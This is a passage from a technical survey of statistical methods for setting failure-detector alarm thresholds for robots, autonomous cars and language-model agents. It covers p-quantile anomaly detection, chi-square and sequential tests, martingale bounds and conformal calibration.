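3. When the time step arrives, calculate the observed cost from the actual positions.
4. Raise an alarm if at most n of the M predicted costs are higher than the observed cost.

The planner has already drawn the trajectories and calculated their costs, so the detector adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of computation.

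Choosing M and n requires a definition of what the detector should catch. Farid and colleagues call an observed cost a p-quantile anomaly if it lies in the top fraction p of the predicted cost distribution. With p = 5%, a cost is an anomaly if the predictor gave a probability of at most 5% to a cost that high or higher. An anomaly is therefore relative to the prediction. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a car will cut in, the observed cost is not an anomaly, even if the manoeuvre is dangerous.

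With the exact cutoff for the top 5% of costs, the detector would make no mistakes about anomalies. The cost distribution usually has no formula, so the detector must estimate this cutoff from M samples, and its mistakes come from random variation in those samples.

### Why the two bounds add up to one

If costs vary continuously, each predicted cost has probability exactly p of falling above the border, and the number that fall above it follows a binomial distribution.

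In a false alarm, the observed cost is below the border, but at most n predicted costs are higher than it. Every predicted cost above the border is also higher than the observed cost, so at most n of them can be above the border. Therefore

FPR ≤ P(Binomial(M, p) ≤ n)

In a missed anomaly, the observed cost is on or above the border, but at least n + 1 predicted costs are higher still. All of those are above the border as well, so

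FNR ≤ P(Binomial(M, p) ≥ n + 1)

The reasoning is the same as for the order-statistic rule, with predicted costs in place of recorded successes. For p = 5%, M = 59 and n = 0, the FPR bound is 0.95^59, or 4.85%, and the FNR bound is 95.15%. As with recorded successes, 59 is the smallest M that brings the FPR bound below 5%. The two bounds always add up to 100%, because the number of predicted costs above the border is either at most n or at least n + 1, so a team can make either bound small but not both.

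The conflict comes from observed costs close to the border. Let u be the share of the predicted distribution that lies above the observed cost. The probability of an alarm is then P(Binomial(M, u) ≤ n), which falls smoothly as u rises. With 59 samples, n = 0 keeps the FPR bound below 5%, and n = 6 does the same for the FNR bound:

| Share of predictions above the observed cost (u) | Anomaly at p = 5%? | Chance of an alarm, n = 0 | Chance of an alarm, n = 6 |
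|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | On the border | 4.8% | 97.3% |
| 10% | No | 0.2% | 62% |
| 20% | No | under 0.1% | 3.5% |

The detector should raise an alarm for a cost just inside the border and not for one just outside, but the chance of an alarm is almost the same for both. That chance is the worst-case FPR, and 100% minus it is the worst-case FNR. The argument about failures that look like successes leads to the same limit.

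Farid and colleagues are only partly right to describe the conflict as a limitation of their analysis, not of the detector. No analysis could lower either bound and still have it hold for every possible observed cost, because the error rate gets arbitrarily close to the bound as the cost approaches the border. The actual error rates can still both be low if few observed costs fall near the border. With n = 6, for example, the FPR bound is 97.3%, but a cost that 20% of the predictions exceed sets off an alarm only 3.5% of the time.

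### A tolerance zone around the border

A team can avoid the conflict by not requiring a correct answer near the border. Farid and colleagues do not consider this option, and the calculation that follows is not theirs. Suppose the detector has to catch costs in the top 5% and raise no alarm for costs outside the top 35%, and that either response is acceptable in between. The two worst cases are now at different places:

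FNR ≤ P(Binomial(M, 0.05) ≥ n + 1)

FPR ≤ P(Binomial(M, 0.35) ≤ n)

With M = 16 and n = 2, the bounds are 4.3% for the FNR and 4.5% for the FPR. Sixteen is the smallest number of samples that brings both below 5%. Inside the zone, whether the detector raises an alarm is close to arbitrary. For example, a cost that 15% of the predictions exceed sets off an alarm 56% of the time.

A narrower zone takes more samples. The 59 samples and n = 6 from the table are enough for a zone from 5% to 20%, but a zone from 5% to 10% takes about 300. Sampling from a model takes only computing time, so it is much easier than recording failures. However, nothing limits how many observed costs fall inside the zone. If the predicted distribution is accurate, a zone from 5% to 35% will contain 30% of them.

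### The test on nuPlan

Farid and colleagues tested their detector on nuPlan, a driving dataset with a simulator in which other road users can react to the car. The detector monitored Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts the movements of several road users at once. The test covered 260 driving scenarios, divided into 2,568 prediction horizons, the short periods over which the network predicts movement.

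The researchers labelled every horizon by hand from plots of the true and predicted trajectories, marking a horizon as positive if a wrong prediction mattered for the car. They did not look at costs or likelihoods, so that the labels would be independent of the detectors. Only about 90 horizons (3.5%) were positive.

They used p = 5%, a common convention in statistics, and tried two settings. One kept the FPR bound below 5% and the other kept the FNR bound below 5%. They compared these with other detectors whose thresholds also need no labelled data:

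- Two degradation tests use the predicted costs as a reference and raise an alarm when the observed costs are significantly higher, with a significance level of 5%. The uniform test compares weighted averages over time, and the partial test uses only some of the time steps.
- A reachability detector ignores the predictions. It raises an alarm if another road user could cause a collision by trying to, within fixed limits on steering and acceleration.
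- One ensemble raises an alarm only if the p-quantile detector (FPR setting), both degradation tests and the reachability detector all do. The other uses the FNR setting and raises an alarm if any of the four does.

The PPV column below is calculated from the measured rates and the 3.5% share of positives:

| Detector | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-quantile, FNR setting | 4.2% | 13.9% | 43% |
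| p-quantile, FPR setting | 3.4% | 28.8% | 43% |
| Partial degradation test | 3.7% | 26.3% | 42% |
| Uniform degradation test | 3.5% | 29.9% | 42% |
| Reachability | 11.8% | 48.6% | 14% |
| Ensemble, any alarm | 15.2% | 8.7% | 18% |
| Ensemble, all alarms | 1.5% | 61.6% | 48% |

The FPR setting stayed within its 5% limit. The FNR setting missed 13.9% of the positive horizons, almost three times its limit. Its FPR was only 4.2%, although the formula allows more than 95%. The two settings raised alarms at similar rates, in about 5.8% and 7.1% of horizons, so few observed costs can have fallen between their thresholds.

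Farid and colleagues conclude that their detector performs very well without any data, and that a designer who worries most about missed failures might prefer the ensemble that reacts to any alarm. It missed the fewest failures, but still more than 5%, and fewer than one in five of its alarms were real. The degradation tests did about as well as the FPR setting, since with only 90 positives, the gap between FNRs of 26.3% and 28.8% is two or three horizons. All three detectors compare observed costs with predicted ones, so the results are better evidence for that comparison than for the binomial formula.

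The typical errors also show how much the detector depends on the predictor. The detector missed failures when the prediction was wrong but widely spread, because the observed cost did not stand out. It raised false alarms in ordinary traffic when other road users were very close and the predictions were narrow.

A second experiment used 3,890 horizons from recordings of human drivers, none of which contained a collision or an unsafe situation. The FPR setting raised an alarm in 5.4% of these horizons and the FNR setting in 6.4%. These would all be false alarms for a monitor that stops the car, but Farid and colleagues use them to find moments that are useful for improving the predictor, such as when a pedestrian who was predicted to stand still walked quickly towards the car.

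In a third experiment, the fallback was only to plan again, so an unnecessary alarm wasted some computing time. The car began with a ten-second plan and made a new one when the detector, with p = 25%, found an anomaly. The average time between plans ranged from 3.55 seconds when following another vehicle to 5.23 seconds when stopping at a traffic light.

### What the probability refers to

The probability in the two bounds is only over the random draw of predictions. Suppose a cyclist has just swerved and the observed cost is known. The FPR and FNR are then the error rates the detector would have if it repeatedly drew M new predictions for that same moment. The bounds hold at every moment, so they also hold on average over any mixture of driving situations. But they only cover whether the detector correctly recognises a p-quantile anomaly. With a million samples, it would almost never be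 wrong about that but could still be poor at recognising dangerous mispredictions.

Treating an anomaly as a failure assumes that the predicted distribution approximates reality well. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that the observed cost may not come from that distribution, since it may depend on things the model leaves out. They consider it reasonable to expect the observed and predicted costs to be similar when the predictions are good and the car follows its plan.

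Even a perfectly accurate predictor produces anomalies. If the predicted distribution is exactly right, the observed cost is exchangeable with the M predicted costs, and the ranking argument gives

P(alarm) = (n + 1) / (M + 1)

With 59 samples, the formula gives an alarm rate of 1.7% for n = 0 and 11.7% for n = 6. These would all be false alarms in the everyday sense, because nothing is wrong with the predictor. The formula is the conformal guarantee with the model's samples as calibration data, and it holds only as far as the model is accurate.

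The nuPlan results suggest that the predicted costs did not match the observed costs very well. Farid and colleagues found that the best setting in hindsight, with an FPR of 8.4% and an FNR of 7.9%, treated roughly the top 35% of predicted costs as anomalies. If the predictions had been accurate, about 35% of individual observed costs would have been in that range. Yet this setting raised an alarm in only about 11% of horizons, even though each horizon contains several checks, so the observed costs in ordinary driving must usually have been lower than predicted.

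This mismatch also explains why the FNR exceeded its limit. The labellers counted many costs outside the top 5% as failures, and the bound does not cover those. Farid and colleagues suggest using a small dataset to find a suitable p, but the method then needs data, and a team with labelled failures has better options. One is the order-statistic rule, which requires no assumption about the predictor. It needs 59 failures for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, and the nuPlan test had more than that, although horizons from the same scenario are not independent.

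### Repeated checks

The bounds apply to one road user at one time step, but an alarm for any road user at any step counts as an alarm for the whole horizon. With five neighbours and four time steps, there are 20 checks. Even if the predictor is exactly right and each check has only a 1.7% chance of an alarm, the chance for the horizon can be as high as 33%. The measured FPR of 3.4% is per horizon and the 5% bound is per check, so the measured FPR being below 5% does not confirm the theorem.

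On the road, the number of interruptions per hour matters more than either rate. A car that starts a new horizon every two seconds goes through 1,800 an hour, so an FPR of 3.4% would give about 60 false alarms. Some of these would have the same cause. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that prediction windows overlap, so a single harmless situation can cause several alarms in a row. It therefore counts consecutive alarms as one event and compares detectors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false events per minute. It says its 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure a more practical rate, such as one per hour.

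Farid and colleagues propose that the detector raise an alarm only after several anomalies. This would remove isolated false alarms but delay correct alarms, and the two bounds would no longer apply without a new proof.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

Farid and colleagues also interpret their FPR bound as a claim about the PPV, which an FPR bound alone cannot support. They write that if the detector raises an alarm, the observed cost lies in the top share p with a probability of at least one minus the bound. For the FPR setting, this would mean that at least 95% of alarms mark real anomalies.

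For example, suppose the predictor slightly exaggerates every danger, so that exactly 6% of the predicted costs are always higher than the observed cost. The observed cost is then never in the top 5%, so there are no anomalies. With 59 samples and n = 0, the detector still raises an alarm in 0.94^59, or 2.6%, of the checks. All of these alarms are false, but the FPR is within its bound.

The interpretation happens to be correct if the predictor is exactly right. All values of u are then equally likely, and the share of alarms that do not mark an anomaly is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. About 95% of alarms would be right, but only in the sense that an event with a probability of 5% or less had occurred, and such events occur regularly.

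For human-judged failures, the PPV was much lower. At the FPR setting, the detector caught about 64 of the 90 positive horizons and raised about 84 false alarms, so 43% of its alarms were real. Similarly, the FNR bound limits the share of anomalies that the detector misses, not the chance that an anomaly is present when there is no alarm.

### Later detectors with a model as the reference

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* independently tests the p-quantile detector on 96 simulated driving scenarios of 20 seconds each. The detector flagged all 96. The predictor had learned from recorded traffic, and the simulated drivers behaved differently, which the paper says made the predicted outcomes very different from the real ones. In nuPlan, by contrast, observed costs were usually lower than predicted. An inaccurate predictor can therefore make the detector either too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

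The paper's own measure compares the car's action with the best action it could have taken, given what the other drivers actually did, so it does not rely on the predictions. It can only be computed afterwards, which makes it useful for finding failures in recordings but too late to warn the car. It also still requires choosing a threshold, and the researchers took the 20 scenarios with the highest values.

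*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to perception errors. Suppose the radar detects a car that the camera missed. The detector predicts a distribution of costs for the scene as perceived and another for an alternative scene that includes the missed car. It sets a cost limit at a high quantile of the first distribution, such as the 99th percentile. It then estimates the probability that the alternative scene's cost exceeds that limit when the perceived scene's does not, and raises an alarm if this probability is above 90% with high confidence.

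The researchers tested the detector on 100 nuPlan scenarios with artificial perception errors, drawing 1,000 predicted costs from each version of the scene. It achieved twice the F1 score of the best competing method and warned of collisions an average of 4.72 seconds ahead. The researchers made the alternative scenes by adding a little noise to the true ones, which favoured the detector. A real system would have to work out the alternative from conflicting sensors.

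The confidence statement again covers only the randomness of the samples, and at the best-performing setting it does not cover even that. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, the formula adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, to the quantile. A 99% quantile therefore requires a cost that at least 102.9% of the samples stay at or below, which is impossible. The guaranteed probability is then zero, and the published rule would never raise an alarm. At this confidence level, a 99% quantile needs at least 14,979 samples. The measured results at this setting may still be a fair guide to the detector's accuracy, but the theorem does not support them.

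### Checking the model against observations

These thresholds are only as good as the predicted distribution, so another approach is to monitor the distribution itself. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score each prediction by the probability it gave to what happened next. Their monitor reports intervals for the model's average score throughout the run, and with high probability every interval is correct.

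They tested it on eight small finite-state models, comparing the originals with faulty copies. When they severely distorted the probabilities, the monitor identified the original as better after 29 to 52 observations on average. With milder errors, it took 71 to 105 observations for five of the models and reached no decision within 1,000 for the other three, by which point a robot's run could easily be over.

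*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the observations contradict the model. The method also works for a model that gives a range for each probability, which is more realistic for a model learned from limited data. The monitor starts with the number 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a factor that depends on the outcome. It chooses the factors before each outcome so that their expected value is at most 1 if the model is correct. The alarm goes off when the number reaches 20, and for a correct model the chance of this is at most 5%, however long the run.

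In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line. The model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success, but a wind makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. For a move to the right, the factor could be 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a slip. Its expected value is at most 0.995 under the model but 1.065 in the wind, so the number it multiplies tends to grow.

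A monitor that does not distinguish the two directions could miss the wind, because if the agent moves left and right equally often, its overall success rate is 75%, in the middle of the model's range.

Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 combinations of environment and model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. In each of the 148 combinations where the model was correct, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm. They measured missed mismatches on the runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their monitor missed 5.0% of these, one based on the scores of Henzinger and colleagues missed 15.8%, and one that estimates each transition separately missed 21.5%. In environments with wind, using the agent's position as well as the predicted probabilities almost doubled the number of runs in which the monitor found the mismatch.

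The 5% limit covers the whole run, which solves the problem of repeated checks. But an alarm means only that the model is wrong, and the current error may not be dangerous. These monitors could therefore check the assumption behind the p-quantile detector over a long drive, but they could not replace that detector. The tests also used models with a finite number of states, which are much simpler than a neural network that predicts traffic.

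For robot arms, the reference could be a world model, which predicts what the camera will see after a given movement. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested such models on 484 simulated action sequences that were known to fail. After standard fine-tuning, a model predicted apparent success in 80% of these cases. Further training on examples of failed actions reduced this to 38% on average. On a real arm, the share fell from 90% to 33%. A detector that raises an alarm only when the model predicts a failure would therefore miss many failures even after this training. A detector that compares predictions with observations could still detect the difference, but only once the failure had begun.

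Recent detectors for robot arms mostly use a world model to calculate the score but still set the threshold from recorded runs. One detector that Huang and colleagues compared draws 16 predictions from a world model and measures their spread. Its threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures in long tasks from a world model's predictions, also calibrates on held-out successful runs and acknowledges that its guarantee depends on those runs matching the conditions of use. As with a detector trained in simulation, errors in the model don't invalidate the limit on false alarms when the threshold comes from recorded runs.

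## Thresholds from an assumed noise law or a martingale bound

The chi-square test, Wald's sequential test and Ville's inequality can all set alarm thresholds without held-out data if their assumptions hold. The chi-square test assumes a known distribution for normal sensor noise. Wald's test also assumes a known distribution for failures, which lets it limit both the false-alarm and missed-detection rates. Ville's inequality gives a threshold that stays valid however long a run lasts. A learned component usually breaks at least one of these assumptions.

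### The chi-square test on residuals

In model-based fault detection, a physical model predicts the next sensor readings. The detector examines the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and predicted values. Suppose a model of the cup-placing arm predicts the gripper's position in two directions. In normal operation, the two residuals are independent and Gaussian, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 2 mm. The score is

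z = (r₁/σ)² + (r₂/σ)²

Residuals of 4 mm and 3 mm give a score of 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. If the residuals are correlated, the score is rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix.

*Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains that such a sum of squared Gaussian variables follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. For two sensors, the score exceeds c with probability e^(−c/2). Setting this probability to 5% gives c = −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99, so a score of 6.25 raises an alarm.

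The 5% applies to a single time step. The 0.05% per step that keeps a run of 100 steps within 5% requires a threshold of 15.2. Both thresholds depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation:

| True standard deviation ÷ assumed one | False alarms per step, threshold 5.99 | False alarms per run of 100 independent steps, threshold 15.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1.2 | 12.5% | 40% |
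| 1.5 | 26% | 97% |
| 2 | 47% | over 99.9% |

More sensors make the problem worse. With ten sensors, if the true standard deviation of the noise is 1.5 times the assumed one, the false-alarm rate per step rises from 5% to 62%.

The shape of the noise distribution matters too, especially when the target false alarm rate is low. Suppose the noise has three times its usual standard deviation in a random 10% of steps. If the team knows the overall standard deviation exactly and assumes Gaussian noise, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gives 5.9%, but one set for 0.1% gives 2.5%, or 25 times the target. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) approximates the noise with a mixture of Gaussian distributions and searches for the threshold that gives the desired rate. This method still requires a known noise distribution.

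If a neural network makes the predictions, the residuals include its errors. Nobody knows the distribution of these errors in advance, and it can change with the lighting or the task. A team could estimate it from recorded runs, but those runs would be held-out data, and the order-statistic rule could use them to set a threshold without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

The test also has no model of failure. A fault that shifts one gripper reading by 4 mm raises an alarm in 42% of steps, but calculating that rate requires knowing the size of the shift. *Filtering Approaches* describes attackers who exploit the lack of a failure model by keeping the score just below the threshold or by triggering alarms at the rate the operator expects from noise.

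### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test compares two complete explanations of the data. Let p₀ be the distribution of observations in successful runs and p₁ the distribution in failed ones. After each observation, the detector calculates

L = p₁(observations so far) / p₀(observations so far)

It raises an alarm when L reaches an upper threshold A and declares the run normal when L falls to a lower threshold B. It keeps observing while L is between the two.

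To derive the thresholds, let α be the FPR and β the FNR. (In the section on bounding both rates, β was a target for the TPR.) Any sequence of observations that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable in a failed run as in a successful one. Adding up all such sequences gives

1 − β ≥ A × α, so A ≤ (1 − β)/α

Any sequence that ends in the verdict "normal" is at most B times as probable in a failed run, so

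β ≤ B × (1 − α), or B ≥ β/(1 − α)

Wald's test sets each threshold equal to its limit. For α = 5% and β = 10%, the upper threshold is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower one is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105.

These values are slightly approximate because L usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. The true FPR can be as high as 5.6% and the true FNR as high as 10.5%, but their sum cannot exceed 15%. Thresholds of 20 and 0.1 keep each rate strictly within its own limit.

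*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check, before deployment, whether a language-model agent has become worse. In its example, a good agent passes 90% of tasks and a worse one 80%, with the same α and β as above. Each failed task doubles L, because the worse agent is twice as likely to fail, and each passed task multiplies L by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. L starts at 1, so the test raises an alarm after five failures in a row and clears the agent after 20 passes in a row.

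Wald's test needs fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials because it stops early in clear cases. *AgentAssay* gives the fixed number as about 109 and the average for Wald's test as 52 for a good agent and 34 for a worse one. The figure of 34 is too low, because Wald's formulas give about 54 trials in both cases and no test with these error rates can have a lower average. With the corrected figure, Wald's test still saves about half the trials.

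The test controls both errors only because it assumes that both distributions are known. An agent that passes about 85.5% of tasks matches neither distribution, and the test would raise an alarm for it roughly 44% of the time. Either answer is acceptable between 80% and 90%, as in the previous section's tolerance zone.

For a robot policy, p₁ would have to describe every way of failing, including failures nobody has seen. The ratio must also account for dependence between steps. If three nearly identical camera images are treated as independent observations, a ratio of 2.7 becomes 2.7³, or almost 20, and raises an alarm.

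### Ville's inequality

Setting β to zero in Wald's formulas gives an upper threshold of 1/α and a lower threshold of zero. The detector then never declares a run normal, and its upper threshold no longer depends on the failure distribution. Ville's inequality shows that the upper threshold is also valid for many statistics other than likelihood ratios.

A martingale is a sequence of numbers whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. Wald's L is a martingale in successful runs, because the average of p₁/p₀ under p₀ is 1. Ville's inequality states that if M is a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, then

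P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

In the proof, M is a gambler's wealth in a fair game, starting at 1. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the expected wealth is still at most 1. It is also at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so that probability is at most α. The same argument works for a supermartingale, whose expected next value is at most the current one.

The threshold of 20 for a 5% limit thus needs no data and no correction for the length of the run. Kurečka and colleagues, whose model monitors used this threshold, also prove that in their setting, for any detector with a valid false-alarm limit, there is a betting detector with the same limit that never raises its alarm later than the original.

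The difficulty is constructing evidence that is a martingale in normal operation. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a robot that either moves 0.01 units towards a target or slips back by the same distance. The design assumes that the robot slips in at most 25% of steps, but it slips more often on a hill. At each step, the detector stakes a share λ of its current evidence. A slip multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.75λ, and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − 0.25λ. If the probability of a slip is 25%, the expected factor is exactly 1.

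On a slope where the robot slips half the time, a full stake of λ = 1 makes the evidence grow by about 15% per step in the long run, so it takes around 22 steps to go from 1 to 20. These bets require knowing the step size and the normal slip rate. Giacobbe and colleagues also give a more conservative version that assumes only that the distance to the target cannot fall below zero. At a distance of 5, a slip then adds at most 0.2% to the evidence. With this version, the evidence does not grow on average when the robot slips half the time, even though the robot is making no progress.

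A detector can also gather evidence from a stream whose distribution is unknown, if the stream is exchangeable. *WATCH* (2025) describes conformal test martingales, which bet on conformal p-values, the ranks of new scores among earlier ones. Since the steps of a run are generally not exchangeable, the detector would need one score per run. It could then show that the arm's behaviour has changed since last week. But an arm that has failed at a constant rate since the first run produces an exchangeable stream, which would give the detector no evidence for an alarm.

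### False-alarm rates in recent monitors

For language-model agents, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, build the evidence from the scores that a second model, the verifier, gives to each of the agent's steps. They use Wald's ratio, with the joint distribution of all scores so far, so they do not assume that steps are independent. If the two distributions were known exactly, the threshold 1/α would need no calibration data. Since they are not, the researchers train a classifier for each step to estimate the probability g that the agent will succeed. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is

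L = (1 − g)/g × (share of successes)/(share of failures)

If half of all runs succeed and α is 5%, the alarm goes off when g falls to 1/21, or 4.8%.

If g has errors, the estimated ratio may not be a martingale. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the consequences with a variant of Ville's threshold that uses more of the permitted error by lowering the threshold at the last step. Its false-alarm rate on the HotpotQA question set was 41%, only slightly above the limit of 40%, but that limit is very loose. The variant also exceeded its limit on mathematical problems but not on medical questions.

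Their own method keeps the estimated ratio but sets the threshold by applying the order-statistic rule to held-out successes. At the same limit, it had a false-alarm rate of 31% and caught 78% of failures, compared with 84% for the Ville variant. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that this replaces an exact guarantee with a high-confidence one. However, the exact guarantee was never available with estimated distributions. *Learn then Bet* (2026) bounds both error rates of a betting monitor and uses the same recorded trajectories for training and calibration, so it still needs recordings but not a separate held-out set.

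A detector can avoid estimating distributions if it bets on an average instead. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor programs that follow an object through a video. Each frame has a quality score between 0 and 1, based on how well the predicted box around the object fits the true one. Normal operation means that the expected score, given the past, is at least 0.55. The factor for each frame is

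1 + λ × (0.55 − quality)

In normal operation, the expected value of the evidence is at most 1, whatever the distribution and however the frames depend on each other. If quality falls to 0.2 and λ is 0.9, the evidence passes 10, the threshold for a 10% limit, after nine frames. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) derives the same kind of guarantee for the risk of a deployed model.

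Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested 50 videos from each of four datasets, with 50 slightly noisy repetitions of each video. The false-alarm rate was between 6.1% and 8.2% on one dataset, 0% on another, and never above the 10% limit. They also smooth the quality score over recent frames. Using the smoothed scores to choose λ is harmless, but if the detector bets on them, one bad frame counts several times and the expected factor can exceed 1.

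The main obstacle to using this detector live is that the true box is unknown. The researchers also tried using the tracker's own confidence as the quality score. The guarantee then covers only average confidence, so a tracker that is confident but wrong satisfies it. In one video, the tracker lost a sheep but one measure of its confidence stayed high, so the detector raised no alarm.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* describes a way to monitor a safety argument based on a barrier certificate, a nonnegative function of the robot's state that meets two conditions. It is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value at the next step is never above its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is then at most the function's starting value. A function learned from data may not meet the second condition, and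 the monitor checks for evidence that it doesn't.

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the direct method uses the barrier value as evidence and raises an alarm when that value reaches 20 times its starting level. If the value starts at 0.1, the alarm comes at 2, but the robot may leave the safe region at 1. An adaptive method therefore bets on individual rises in the value and stops betting when recent changes have been downward. The paper's simulations with a valid certificate used 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points. The highest false-alarm rate from any starting point was 4.8% for the direct method and 0.9% for the adaptive one. For two invalid certificates, the adaptive method's alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting points, compared with 18% and 24% for the direct method.

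The paper also tested the adaptive method on a vision-language-action policy with deliberate faults, such as rotated movement commands. Without the monitor, the robot arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm at each alarm reduced this to 19. No run without a fault raised an alarm. These results used a threshold that was lower early in the run, which increased the theoretical false-alarm limit from 10% to 27%. With the standard threshold, which keeps the limit at 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In many of the missed cases, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

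As with the model monitors in the previous section, an alarm does not necessarily mean danger. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none left the safe region.

### Average time to a false alarm

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This suits separate runs, where the evidence restarts at 1 for each run, but the chance of a false alarm still adds up over many runs. To keep it within 5% for a day of 200 successful runs, the team could allow 0.025% per run. The threshold would rise from 20 to 4,000, and evidence that grows by a constant factor at each step would take almost three times as long to reach it.

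In a long stream without restarts, normal operation can reduce the evidence and delay detection. If the hill robot's detector always bets the full stake, 100 normal steps typically reduce the evidence from 1 to about 0.0005. Once the slope begins, the evidence then takes about 78 steps to reach 20, instead of the 22 it would take from 1. The adaptive bets on barrier values reduce this loss by pausing.

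Change detection, which looks for the moment when a stream's distribution changes, usually solves the problem with CUSUM (cumulative sum). In its multiplicative form, CUSUM resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It therefore reacts about equally fast whenever the change comes, but any normal stream eventually produces a false alarm if it runs long enough. The guarantee is instead a minimum for the average time until a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, that minimum is 1,000 steps, and the hill robot's detector needs around 51 steps to notice the slope. With a threshold of 20, the minimum is only 20 steps.

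*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows that, for the chi-square test with independent residuals, the average number of steps between false alarms is one divided by the false-alarm rate per step. A 5% rate means a false alarm every 20 steps on average.

A detector can average 1,000 steps to its first false alarm and still be likely to raise one sooner. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at each step, the chance of at least one is 63% within 1,000 steps and 10% within 100. A detector that raises its first false alarm at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 the other half has the same average. Under Ville's 5% limit, by contrast, at least 95% of normal streams never produce a false alarm, so the average time to the first one is infinite.

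The average time to a false alarm is hard to set when a detector's successive tests are dependent. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) examines detectors that compare a sliding window of recent data with reference data. Consecutive windows share almost all their data, so if one raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. A threshold that gives the first window the intended false-alarm rate therefore gives later windows a lower one. Cobb and colleagues find that the actual average time is often orders of magnitude longer than intended, which also delays the detection of real changes.

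They distinguish between bounding the average time from below, as such a detector does, and targeting a particular value. To reach a target, they simulate windows from the reference data and choose a separate threshold for each of the first steps to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. The method corrects for overlapping windows but assumes that the observations are independent, which consecutive camera images are not. It also needs a large set of normal recordings, so the threshold no longer comes from a formula alone.

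## Thresholds from training data, unlabelled data and later feedback

A team that cannot spare any runs for calibration still has its training data. Once the arm is in use, the team also has new runs, though it doesn't know their outcomes at first. Both can help set a threshold, but the usual ranking argument does not apply to them directly.

### Why training scores are too low

If a detector scores each run by its distance to the nearest run in its training data, every training run scores zero. A threshold based on those scores would also be zero, and practically every new run would raise an alarm. Most detectors memorise less than this, but they still fit their training data better than new data.

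For some models the size of the effect is known. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, use an exact formula that holds for linear regression and some of its extensions:

error on a case left out of training = training error / (1 − S)

S ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly a training run pulls the model's prediction for that run towards its actual outcome. In ordinary linear regression, the average S is the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of training runs. With 50 parameters and 100 runs, the average is one half, so training errors are about half as large as errors on new runs. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold that 5% of training errors exceed has a false-alarm rate of about 33% on new runs.

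In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detectors of unfamiliar images, texts and documents had a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The average rate was 19.4% with thresholds from training data and 10.0% with thresholds from held-out test data. The paper attributes the difference to drift between the training and test data. However, overfitting may explain part of it, because the features were rescaled using the training data alone and some of the networks had been trained on the same images.

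### Repairing the scores by refitting

Full conformal prediction avoids the problem by giving the new run the same advantage as the others. For a detector, it works as follows.

1. Add the new run to the n recorded successes.
2. Train the detector on all n + 1 runs.
3. Score all of them with this detector.
4. Raise an alarm if the new run's score is among the highest α(n + 1), rounded down.

The new run has now influenced the detector in the same way as the others, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and the false-alarm rate is at most α. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that training must treat all the data symmetrically. Training in random order meets this condition, but fine-tuning a finished detector on the new run violates it.

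The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. To predict an unknown outcome, it has to retrain the model for every value the outcome might take. A failure detector observes the new run, so it needs only one refit per run, but the run's highest score isn't available until the run is over, when it is too late to stop the arm.

Cross-conformal methods do all their training in advance. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes how to divide the recorded runs into groups, for example ten, and train one detector for each group, leaving that group out. Each run then gets a score from a detector that was not trained on it. In the extreme case, each detector leaves out a single run.

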